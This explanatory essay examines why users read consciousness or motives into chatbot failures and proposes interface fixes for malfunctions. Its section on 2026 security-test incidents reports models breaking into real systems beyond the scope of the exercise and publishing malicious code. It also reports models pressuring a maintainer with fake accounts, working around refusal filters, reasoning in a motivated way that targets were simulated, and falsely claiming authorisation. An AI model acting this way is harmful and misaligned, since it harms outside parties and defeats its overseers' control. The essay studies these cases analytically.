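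A passing feeling that an AI is sentient is more common than a settled belief that it is. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed thousands of people in over 70 countries, and 36.3% said that an AI had at some point seemed conscious or truly understood their emotions. That question combines two different experiences, since people can feel understood by something they don't think is conscious, such as a song.

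The link between use and belief is also uncertain. In the 2024 study by Colombatto and colleagues, people who used companion apps such as Replika more often gave ChatGPT higher ratings for consciousness, but people who used ChatGPT and similar chatbots more often did not. If glitches were a major cause of belief in chatbot consciousness, heavy users of any chatbot might be expected to give higher ratings, since they see more glitches. But heavy users also have more chances to learn that a new conversation fixes many problems, which could cancel the effect. People already inclined to see minds in machines may also be more drawn to companion apps.

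### Trust and consciousness

The same 410 people also took a quiz in which they said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they thought was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. The answers they saw actually came from an earlier participant. When the two answers differed, people switched 58% of the time.

People who saw ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to take its advice. Those who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to take it, while those who credited it with more emotions were slightly less likely to. Yet people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of .25).

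The consciousness ratings may still be sincere, because whether ChatGPT has feelings has no bearing on whether it knows the population of Colombia. A better test would use advice about a relationship or a bereavement, where a person might reasonably prefer an adviser who feels something. Colombatto and colleagues also suggest that emotions may matter more for personal advice.

### Ten things that "it's conscious" can mean

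Two people who say that a chatbot is conscious can mean different things. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes behind such statements, according to how committed people are to saying so, whether they believe it, and whether the belief is pathological. The table follows his order, which is only approximate. Some examples are his and others come from the cases above.

| Attitude | What the speaker is doing | Possible example |
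|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | Implying it for some advantage, and ready to take it back | Replika's makers sell an "empathetic friend" but state elsewhere that it isn't sentient |
| Conformist affirmation | Giving the answer that seems expected | A survey respondent who picks a number above 1 to be agreeable |
| Allegiance affirmation | Showing loyalty to a group | A regular on a forum for awakened chatbots |
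| Imaginative affirmation | Treating it as true within a game or story | Someone who enjoys playing along with "free Sydney" |
| Acceptance | Acting on it without judging it true | A user who avoids insulting chatbots, just in case |
| In-between belief | Sincerely asserting it, but with other reactions that don't fit | A user who says it and still automatically associates chatbots with words like "unaware" |
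| Unbiased belief | Believing it on the evidence available, and open to correction | A newcomer impressed by a first conversation |
| Biased belief | Believing it and explaining away contrary evidence | A lonely user who finds the belief comforting |
| Non-bizarre delusion | Holding an implausible but possible belief rigidly, at a cost to their life | A user certain of a chatbot's love, whose marriage ends over it |
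| Bizarre delusion | Holding a fantastical belief in the same way | A user who thinks the chatbot is a god |

ELIZA's users could have had several of these attitudes. Peters counts a belief as a delusion only if it resists strong evidence and makes it harder for the person to function, and a request for privacy shows neither. Some users may have been like his newcomer, who has no better explanation for a program that seems to listen.

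Lemoine risked his job to make his claim and repeated it to a sceptical public, so he probably held some kind of belief in it and wasn't pretending, being polite or playing. Whether that belief was biased depends on how he would have responded to good evidence against it, and we can't tell that from the published transcript.

Roose is almost the reverse of an in-between believer, since he denied that the chatbot was sentient but was disturbed by it. Peters allows for such conflicts, as when people deny that chatbots are conscious but feel guilty after insulting one. Brooks doesn't fit the table well, because his central beliefs were about mathematics and saving the world. He also gave them up, which not everyone in his situation manages to do.

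The communities Lopez described probably contain nearly all of these attitudes. A post announcing that a chatbot has awakened could come from someone in serious trouble or from someone writing collaborative fiction, and a reader who has only the post may not be able to tell which.

People's actions can also be hard to interpret. Peters discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza (not Weizenbaum's program). He had offered to sacrifice himself if it promised to save humanity. Peters finds this difficult to explain unless the man believed, at least implicitly, that the chatbot was conscious. That is possible, but the man could also have thought it powerful enough to keep the promise without thinking that it felt anything.

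Even a mild statement about motives can be ambiguous. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 27% of companion users said AI seemed to want to keep them talking. Some may have meant that the chatbot enjoyed their company, while others may have meant that the company had designed it to hold their attention. Only 4% said it seemed to hurt their feelings, and 15% said it seemed to make them feel less in touch with reality.

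### When a false belief is excusable

Peters also asks whether people are to blame for irrational beliefs about chatbots. He borrows a test from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who calls an irrational belief epistemically innocent if it helps the person pursue knowledge or understanding in some significant way and they have no access to a less irrational belief that would do the same.

A person who knows little about AI might pass the test. If they can't imagine how a machine could produce such humanlike replies, an expert's denial that the chatbot is conscious may make no sense to them, whereas the idea that it is conscious gives them a coherent explanation and the confidence to keep exploring. A software developer who ignores a better explanation they already have would fail. Peters places part of the responsibility on companies that design chatbots to seem human.

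The first condition is harder to meet during a malfunction. Believing a chatbot is conscious may help a newcomer talk with it smoothly. That belief is less likely to help the phone company's customer, who would learn more by starting a new conversation than by asking the chatbot about its feelings in the existing one.

### Social behaviour without belief

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon thought that people could treat a computer socially without believing it had a mind. *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) reviews an experiment in which people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when they entered them on the same computer than when they used a different computer or a paper questionnaire. They seemed to be sparing the computer's feelings, yet they denied that they would ever be polite to a machine.

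Nass and Moon called this behaviour mindless. A few social cues, such as language and taking turns, set off habits that people have learned with one another, and they follow these habits without thinking about what they are dealing with. Nass and Moon rejected the idea that the participants sincerely believed a computer deserved to be treated as a person.

More recent research suggests a similar pattern in what people say. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, a systematic review found that users regularly attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none. This happens most reliably when the system, like a chatbot, uses language and responds to what the user does.

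This view and Peters's taxonomy can explain the same behaviour differently. If someone feels guilty after insulting a chatbot, Peters would see a possible sign of an implicit belief that it is conscious, whereas Nass and Moon could explain the guilt as a habit that involves no such belief. One way to test these explanations would be to have people think about what the chatbot is before they respond, which should weaken a habit but might not weaken an implicit belief.

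Mindlessness is a good explanation for why a customer types "please" to a chatbot stuck in a loop, but it can't explain Lemoine, who thought about LaMDA at length and argued his case in public. It also doesn't easily explain someone who spends months publishing a chatbot's manifestos. Habits may make it easier to start treating a chatbot as a person, but these people defended the idea when others challenged it.

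### The users nobody counts

Case reports show that a sequence of events can happen, but not how often it does or whether the first event mattered. Suppose journalists collect 100 cases in which someone became convinced that a chatbot was conscious, and 60 of them began with a glitch. If 60% of all comparable users have also seen a glitch, the glitches made no difference. If only 10% have, users who saw a glitch were 13.5 times as likely to end up in the collection as those who had not, since (60/10) ÷ (40/90) = 13.5. The reports would be identical in both situations, because journalists don't write about users who saw a glitch and didn't conclude that the chatbot was conscious.

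The reports are a selective sample in other ways. Journalists look for striking stories, and the people who tell those stories have usually either escaped the belief or embraced it. People looking back may also pick out an odd reply they barely noticed at the time. Brooks's transcripts avoid this problem because they record his conversations with ChatGPT as they happened, but they cover only one person.

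AI companies could study this better with data they already have. They could take a random sample of conversations with a repetition loop and match each to a similar conversation without one. With users' consent, they could then count how many people in each group go on to ask whether the chatbot is conscious, and how many still say a month later that it is.

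## When a motive is the better explanation

Most of the motives that users have read into malfunctions so far were unsupported or wrong, but it is sometimes justified to explain a language model's behavior by its aims. In 2026, models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The researchers who investigated explained much of what happened by what the models were trying to do, even though they had complete logs and could rerun the models from any point.

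### The argument from usefulness

Dennett defends the intentional stance on the grounds that it lets us predict things that would otherwise be very hard to predict. In *True Believers*, he imagines a Martian who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. A woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears this can predict that a car will soon stop outside with two people in it, one carrying a bottle. The Martian would need an enormous calculation to predict the same thing, and the human's shortcut would look like magic to the Martian. Dennett concludes that the shortcut picks up a real pattern, and that to have beliefs just is to be reliably predictable in this way.

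An intentional explanation has to predict something that a simpler description doesn't. Otherwise, everything would count as a believer. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which someone could credit with a strong desire to stay where it is. The lectern does stay put, but anyone could have predicted that without mentioning a desire. "It wants to keep repeating itself" explains the phone company's forty lines no better than the desire explains the lectern. "It's stalling" is a better candidate because it predicts that the chatbot will try another delay if this one fails, and that prediction could be wrong.

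Many philosophers want more than successful prediction before they credit a model with beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein look for internal states that represent the world and for stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models have such internal states but find the evidence on stable dispositions inconclusive. A chatbot that only answers questions gives little evidence of what it would do to achieve a goal, but a model that works alone for many hours gives much more.

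Philosophers also disagree about what would have the beliefs. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) reports that Keeling and Street argue that the character in a conversation can have a mind, while others separate the character from the process that generates it.

### The model as an actor

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made that separation in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They propose treating a chatbot as playing a character. People can then say that the character wants or fears something, as they would of Hamlet, without saying the same of the model.

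"Role Play with Large Language Models" uses the game of twenty questions to illustrate an important difference between a model and an actor. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a model can answer without having settled on one. If the user regenerates its final answer, the model may name a different object each time, and each may fit its earlier answers. A user who asks which object it "really" had in mind may be wrong to assume that it chose one.

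On this view, Bing's declaration of love belonged to a character that the conversation had brought out. Role play can still do harm. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot tricks someone into sending real money to a real account, learning that the chatbot was only playing a part is little comfort.

The idea of role play has been called an "antidote to anthropomorphism". Ferrario, Termine and Facchini replied in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (2025) that role play is closer to the cause of anthropomorphism. People give one another social roles, sometimes to someone who lacks the abilities the role requires. Their example is a respected entomology teacher who has to teach the history of music. He has read only a few books on the subject, but he plays the clarinet and sounds confident, so his students come to treat him as an expert. Similarly,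 a chatbot that plays a counsellor can lead its user to trust it as one.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different people. Shanahan and colleagues offer researchers a careful way to describe a chatbot. Ferrario and colleagues focus on users, who take part in the scene and help to create the character. A theatre audience knows that the actor playing a doctor can't treat anyone, but a user who has just received sensible medical advice may not be sure that the same is true of the chatbot.

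### Doing without mental words

Some philosophers would rather drop the mental vocabulary. Ferrario and colleagues cite Floridi and Nobre, who object to describing artificial intelligence in terms borrowed from the study of minds. On this view, words such as "attention", "memory" and "hallucination" make a program sound as if it thinks, although it lacks the faculties needed to think or know. Floridi has described next-token prediction as sophisticated statistical auto-completion.

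This objection works well against "sulks" and "panicked", which add little that anyone can check, but less well against "is trying to". If a model has spent a thousand steps pursuing one result, an engineer who refuses to use those words needs another way to predict the next step, and the token probabilities are too detailed to help much. A sceptic could reply that a thermostat also has a purpose but no desires. Both sides would then make the same prediction and disagree mostly about whether the word "goal" implies a mind.

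### Three tests for a goal

If a goal-based explanation has to predict more than a fault-based one, the way to choose between them is to create situations where their predictions differ. Three tests can do this.

A blocking test prevents the system from getting a result in its usual way. If the system has a goal, it should look for another way, whereas a faulty system should stop or keep doing the same thing to no effect.

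In an information test, the tester gives the system a fact that matters to the supposed goal. If the goal is real, the system's behaviour should change in a way that serves it. Any added text can change a language model's behaviour, so the test also needs a control message of similar length that is irrelevant to the goal.

A recurrence test gives the system different tasks. If the system has a goal, its behaviour should vary with the task but lead to the same result. If the same words appear whatever the task, that suggests a fault.

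A navigation app would pass the blocking test, since it finds a new route when a road is closed. The tests can therefore show that a system pursues a goal, but not that it has a mind.

Suppose the engineer blocks the phrase "Let me look into that for you". A chatbot that is stalling should find another way to delay, perhaps by asking for an account number it already has. A chatbot that is stuck may answer the question, but it may also fall into a new loop. That would delay the customer just as much, so the blocking test could mislead the engineer.

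The information test is clearer. Suppose the customer writes that they have decided to stay and only want to know the opening hours. A chatbot that was stalling would have no reason to continue, but one that is stuck will probably print the line again because its input still contains forty copies of it. On recurrence, Xu and colleagues produced the same self-reinforcing pattern with strings of random words, which can hardly serve any motive. Answer thrashing also looks like a fault by the information test, since the model kept writing 48 after working out that the answer was 24.

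### The 2026 break-ins

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. There were seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

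In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets in the incidents because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation as too confident, because the only evidence for the belief was the model's own statements.

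Researchers could test the July explanation, because a model that attacks only what it takes for a simulation should stop when it learns the target is real. Anthropic's researchers returned to earlier points in the logs, edited what the model had seen, and let it continue while another model simulated the outside world's responses.

In the blocking test, Mythos 5 behaved as if it had a goal. It repeatedly failed to get an account it needed, and it kept trying different approaches for over a thousand actions. The researchers also ran a few replays with a filter that refuses dangerous actions. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the refusals, but only with fairly simple changes. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, generally gave up that attack when the filter blocked it.

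The goal seems to have been to finish the exercise, not to attack other people's computers, since a system that wanted to attack them would have had no reason to quit. In another of the incidents, an internal research model lost access to its target partway through. When researchers replayed this and offered the model a way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but an error in the test software kept it running.

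Results from other tasks support this. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 simulated coding jobs that it couldn't complete without crossing a security boundary, the model tried to cross the boundary in about 60% of runs, though none of the jobs involved hacking. But it made no attack in a simplified copy of an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked the company Hugging Face, even though an attack would have helped.

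### Telling the model that its target is real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

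*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI replayed this run. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and changed it, with up to 16 edits, to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation. Separately, they gave Mythos 5 the same summary and asked whether an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

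The table shows what the two groups told the models and how often the models continued. The percentages come from different situations, so they can be compared only within each group of replays.

| Replays | What researchers added | How often the model went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | Signs that the internet was real | About 45%, much the same as without them |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | A plain statement that it had reached a live public system | 0% by the original route |
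| Mythos 5, AISI | 16 edits indicating a real, uninvolved maintainer | Every time |
| Mythos 5, AISI | The same edits and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | 3 of 25 times |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Nothing | About 69% |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | A record showing an established business | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | A notice that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | A stronger note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

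Opus 4.7 is the easier case. It had written that the company was real, so more evidence of that made no difference, but evidence that it lacked permission did. The explanation that it thought it was allowed predicts this pattern well. When researchers asked, it said in 75% of its answers that it was authorised. When they then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that it wasn't authorised.

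Anthropic's July explanation fits Mythos 5's behavior much less well. In the replays in the table's first row, signs of a real internet raised the share in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but had little effect on its actions. The plain statement stopped the original plan, but in 22% of the replays that included it, the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package, which is further evidence of a goal.

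### When the tests disagree

The AISI replays are harder to interpret. With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, yet with all 16 edits it still attacked every time. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. The blocking and recurrence tests indicate that Mythos 5 was pursuing a goal, but information that should have been decisive didn't change its behaviour.

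The information may not have mattered to the goal. If Mythos 5 was trying to finish the exercise, harm to a stranger had no bearing on whether the attack would work, just as a driver who ignores speed limits won't slow down on learning the limit. In another experiment that fits this explanation, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. But these are self-explanations and have the same problems as any others.

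The attack could also have resembled a repetition loop in some ways. In Anthropic's replays, a user's reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. An agent that had accepted the instruction would have no obvious reason to drop it so soon. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action because it is already on it. This might also explain why a plain statement worked in Anthropic's replays while AISI's edits didn't, since the statement was in the latest output the model had seen and AISI's edits were in a summary of earlier work.

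A goal and momentum can act together, because a system's own recent actions may help keep it pursuing a goal. To separate them, researchers could tell the model that the attack can't reach the hidden information, without changing the facts about the maintainer. A model that is pursuing the goal should then change its plan, while one that is carried along by its earlier actions should stick to the plan for a while. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest another explanation, that Mythos 5's training in good conduct carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have the information about its training needed to check this.

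They also think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". When they asked models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 types of clearly invalid argument. For example, a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant supposedly showed that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the situation was a simulation, which would make the attack acceptable. Less capable Claude models used these arguments less often than Mythos 5 did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation.

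Errors that all point the same way are some evidence of a motive, but a simple fault can also cause them, as when a clock runs slow. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and it had often repeated in its reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read them that way in only 1% of its actions. The earlier text evidently biased how it read the evidence, but that could happen with or without a wish to continue.

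All these replays were simulations, so a model that said its surroundings were simulated was right. This matters most for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's 100 exercises but stated in 89% of all its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Newer Claude models attacked much less but were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, so their lower attack rates may reflect better behaviour or better detection of tests.

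### Goals, feelings and single outputs

"It wanted to" can mean that a system pursues goals, that it feels something, or that it meant to produce this particular output. People often switch between these claims without noticing, but each needs its own evidence.

The tests above concern goals, not feelings. Mythos 5 would look for a way around an obstacle whether or not it felt frustrated. Khadangi separates an experience, a system's report of an experience, and what readers add from their own lives when they interpret the report. "I feel uneasy about being erased" is only a report, which readers interpret through their own experience of unease. Khadangi also asks what exactly would be afraid if an AI feared being shut down, since the same model may be running in many copies and a conversation can resume later on different hardware.

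Explaining a single output by a goal can also mislead people. Anthropic's internal research model eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped its attack. The model stopped when it did largely by luck, although it looks like a deliberate decision. Recognising the company helps explain why it could stop, because it never stopped in replays with a fictitious name. But with the real name, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every further stretch of ten actions offered the same independent chance, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions (1 − 0.945^10). If the chances weren't independent, it might have continued indefinitely.

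The phone company's chatbot could be a similar case. Suppose it does have hidden instructions to delay cancellations, and follows them by offering discounts and asking unnecessary questions. It could still fall into a repetition loop by accident. The customer would then be right that the chatbot was trying to keep them from leaving, but wrong to think it had printed the forty lines for that purpose.

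## What interface design and disclosure can change

The phone company's customer read a motive into forty identical lines partly because nothing on the screen pointed to another cause. The company could have stopped the lines sooner, explained what had gone wrong, or given a better answer when the customer asked why. Each measure in the table interrupts a different step between a failure and the user seeing a motive in it. Experiments with users have mostly tested changes in wording. For the other measures, there is at best evidence that the technology works, but none that it changes how people explain a failure.

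| Measure | What it interrupts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a loop and label it as a fault | The search for a reason to repeat a line | Technical tests of loop prevention; the label is a proposal |
| Mark who is speaking | The impression of impersonation | Technical tests for voice; a proposal for text |
| Announce model changes and lost memory | The idea that the chatbot has turned cold or angry | Some products do this, but its effect on explanations is unknown |
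| Answer "why?" from logs | The invented confession | A proposal |
| Remove feelings from error messages | The attribution of emotions and wishes | Experiments with users |
| Remind users that the chatbot is an AI | The belief that it is human or has a mind | A few experiments, with weak or no effects |

### Stopping a loop and saying so

The software that displays a reply receives it token by token, so it can count repeated lines as they arrive. Pipis and colleagues' research criterion, a run of 30 tokens that appears 20 times, would be too slow for a customer. If the repeated line is ten tokens long, each 30-token run spans three copies, so the criterion is met only at the 22nd copy. A customer-service product could stop the reply at the fourth copy.

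The software should then delete the copies from the model's input before running the model again, because they make another copy likely. It should also show the customer a fault notice in a box that looks different from the chatbot's replies. If the notice appeared as a reply, it would be another line from the character whose behavior the customer is trying to explain.

Some repetition is harmless, as when a user asks for the same sentence a hundred times, so a simple detector will report some faults that never happened. Even a low error rate matters because loops are rare. Suppose 100 in every million replies contain a loop, and the detector catches 99 of them but also stops 0.1% of normal replies. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only 9% of the fault notices would be correct. To raise that share above 90%, developers would have to cut the rate of false alarms to about 0.001%.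 A "Continue" button would make the remaining false alarms less disruptive by letting users resume the reply. It would also give users some control, which should reduce their need to look for a motive if effectance theory is right.

### Labelling speakers, models and lost memory

In role bleed, the model writes the user's next message. The software always has a record of which words the user typed, so it can label everything else as generated text. It can also stop the model at the marker that opens a user's turn. But a model may skip the marker and write "Customer:" in ordinary text. Software that stopped every reply containing such a label would also cut off a play the user had asked for.

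OpenAI's voice classifier ends a call when it detects a deviation in the chatbot's voice. The published tests measure how many deviations it catches, but not what listeners think when the call suddenly ends. A short recorded message about a voice fault might stop them from concluding that the chatbot hung up on them.

A product could print the model's name under each reply and post a dated notice whenever the company replaces the model or rewrites its instructions. Husk's viewers would then have seen from the start that an older model was counting the e's in "seventeen". The software could also draw a line across the conversation to show which messages the model no longer receives, so that a user whose chatbot has forgotten their name would see a likely cause.

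Persona drift is harder to label because there is no single event to announce. Microsoft's limit on Bing session length and the activation capping tested in *The Assistant Axis* are both meant to prevent the drift. A product could also measure how far a model has moved from its usual character and warn the user. But someone who already suspects that a hidden self is emerging might take a warning like "this chatbot is no longer behaving like its usual character" as proof.

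### Answering "why?" from the record

When a user asks a chatbot why it failed, the model usually writes new text that fits the question. A product could instead recognise the question and fill in a fixed template from its logs. The template might give the model's name, the number of repeated lines and the commands an agent ran, with their results. In the Replit case, an answer like this would have listed the deletion and any empty results before it, without claiming that the agent had panicked. A log would also have shown that ChatGPT had not escalated Allan Brooks's conversation, although it told him it had.

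If the model summarises the log in friendlier language, it could add a motive that the log doesn't contain. Showing the log next to the model's answer would at least let users compare the two.

A log can show that a line appeared forty times, but the engineer would still have to rerun the conversation without the repeated lines to find out why. And if the phone company had told its chatbot to delay cancellations, the company would have a reason to leave those instructions out of the template. If it did, customers would get an incomplete answer in a case where a motive is the right explanation.

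### How descriptions affect what people attribute

Users get some idea of what a chatbot is from advertisements and news reports long before it fails. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much such messages matter. In November 2024, they assigned US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. Based on Dennett's three stances, the videos presented language models as machines, with an explanation of how they produce text; as tools, with an explanation of what they are good for; or as possible companions with intentions of their own.

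The 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired. People who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned.

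The machine and tool videos didn't lower the ratings. The emotion ratings were already so low that they could hardly fall, but the cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall. A company may therefore find it easier to increase mind attribution by selling a chatbot as a companion than to reduce it by explaining how the chatbot works.

Chen and colleagues replicated the companion video's effect in August 2025 with 604 new participants. This time, participants also answered factual questions using responses from a fictional model called Theta, and half of those responses contradicted themselves. Among those who had seen the companion video, people who rated language models after this task gave lower cognitive ratings than people who rated them before it (5.41 against 5.83). There was no similar drop in emotional ratings. Seeing a chatbot contradict itself may make it look less intelligent without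 making it look less capable of feeling. But nobody in the study used a version of Theta that didn't contradict itself, so using any chatbot might have had the same effect.

The machine video did affect people's behavior. Participants who had seen it went along with 57% of Theta's contradictory responses, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. Learning how a model works may make people more alert to its faults, even if it doesn't change what they think about its mind.

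Changing the wording of descriptions seems to have weaker effects. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which humanlike or trust-related language made no overall difference to people's judgements of AI products. The chatbot's appearance may not matter much either. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight designs in an experiment with about 1,250 people. The designs ranged from a chatbot called "bot#15789", with a picture of a computer and a distant, procedural writing style, to one called David, with a photograph of a person and a humanlike writing style. The designs accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in how humanlike people found the chatbot, and most of that effect came from the writing style.

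### Apologies and feelings in error messages

Writing style can have a much larger effect when a chatbot explains its own mistakes. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 244 people label 20 images with a chatbot's help. The chatbot suggested the right label for the first 12 images and the wrong one for the last 8. It then apologised, blamed poor cooling, dust and long working hours, and promised to improve. For half of the participants, it expressed sadness, self-blame and helplessness, and called the dust "quite disgusting". For the others, it stated the causes plainly.

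Participants rated the chatbot on seven attributes, including a mind of its own, intentions, desires and consciousness. The emotional version averaged 4.14 out of 7 and the plain version 2.70, a difference of more than one standard deviation. The difference for the unpredictable gadgets in Waytz and colleagues' Study 2 was about a third of a standard deviation. Giving the chatbot a human name and silhouette raised the ratings by less than half a point, as did having it use emojis.

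The researchers had told all participants beforehand that they would be talking to an artificial intelligence. Knowing this evidently didn't cancel the effect of the emotional language. But participants were asked how far the chatbot "exhibited" these attributes, and someone could agree that it exhibited sadness without believing that it was sad.

People who saw emotional language were also more willing to help the chatbot, for instance by correcting a wrong label (4.11 against 3.76 out of 5), and they comforted it more. This could be useful where a product depends on users' corrections, although the story about dust that people sympathised with in this experiment was scripted.

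A simple apology has less effect. *How Interaction Mechanism and Error Responses Influence Users’ Responses* (2024) tested one with 416 people in Germany, who used a shop's chatbot called Mika for tasks such as checking a gift card and tracking a parcel. At two planned points, Mika failed to understand the request and asked the user to rephrase. In one version, it first said that it was sorry and still learning. This version raised satisfaction from 4.90 to 5.18 out of 7, but had no significant effect on how warm or competent Mika seemed, whether people would use it again, or how they felt about the company.

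Nobody in that study rated Mika's mind, so the study can't show whether "I am still learning" makes people think a chatbot has one. The phrase could mislead them in another way, because a language model learns nothing lasting from a customer's complaint. But of the roughly 200 people who saw the apologetic version, 57 didn't notice that the chatbot had said this.

Preventing errors helped users more than apologising for them did. Half of the participants made most of their choices by clicking buttons and the rest by typing. Those who used buttons reported an average of 1.89 errors, compared with 3.31 for those who typed, and were more satisfied.

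Some designers would go further and remove the word "I". *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), a review of ways to make generated text less humanlike, includes a recommendation to avoid first-person expressions of confidence because they may lead people to trust a system too much. It also quotes a suggestion that people may see first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure", as inherently human. The experiments on error messages don't test this idea, because Mika used "I" in both versions, and Li and colleagues varied the chatbot's emotions, not its pronouns.

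### One failure notice in two versions

The phone company could respond to the forty lines with an apology in the chatbot's voice:

> I'm so sorry! I got completely stuck, and I feel awful about wasting your time. I'm still learning, and I promise to do better. Shall we try again?

Or it could put a plain statement in a separate box:

> The chatbot repeated one line because of a fault, and we stopped it. Your contract is still active. You can cancel it now by choosing Cancel contract in Settings. You can start a new chat to ask something else.

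The apology is friendlier and may make the customer slightly more satisfied and patient. But the customer still doesn't know whether the contract has ended, and the suggestion to try again in the same conversation could restart the loop. The apology also gives the chatbot a feeling and an intention to improve, and the company has no evidence for either. A customer who already suspects stalling may find the promise insincere, and one who feels sorry for the chatbot may start asking how it feels.

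The plain statement gives the customer the information they most need and a way to cancel without the chatbot. It may seem cold to someone who has spent half an hour on the problem. It also leaves the cause mostly unexplained, because the software detected only that the line repeated. An engineer could later add that the repeated text made another copy more likely, but only after checking.

An apology from the company might keep some of the warmth of one from the chatbot. "We're sorry this took so long" comes from people who can regret a fault and fix it, so the customer doesn't have to imagine a remorseful chatbot. It would also direct complaints to the company, which is responsible for the fault and the chatbot's instructions.

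The choice is harder for companion apps, because a user who has talked to the same character every evening might find a sudden notice in the company's voice more upsetting than the fault itself.

### Reminders that the chatbot is an AI

Most disclosures concern the product as a whole, unlike a fault notice, which concerns one output. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) notes that the line in Claude's interface stating that it is an AI and can make mistakes is in the smallest font on the screen. A blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute raises the question of whether the similar line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect people from anthropomorphism. Such a line is unlikely to help much during a malfunction, because it appears whether or not anything has gone wrong and so gives users no information about the reply in front of them.

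Saying that a chatbot is an AI is also different from saying that it has no mind. Blake Lemoine already knew that LaMDA was a computer program when he claimed it was sentient, so a reminder that it wasn't human would have given him no new information.

In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) tried a stronger message. They recruited 46 people at fairs, shops, a museum and similar places to talk for 15 minutes to a Replika companion called Jackie. Before the conversation, half read that Jackie simulated social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it", while the others read that its warmth was based on a deep mind and emotion.

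The researchers compared people's ratings of AI in general before the conversation with their ratings of Jackie afterwards. Ratings for the capacity to feel fell by 0.22 points on a 7-point scale among people who had read the mindless description and rose by 0.11 among the others. Ratings for the capacity to think and act rose by 0.22 in the first group and 0.52 in the second. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Still, if a direct statement that Jackie had no mind changed ratings so little, a brief "this is an AI" notice probably changes them less.

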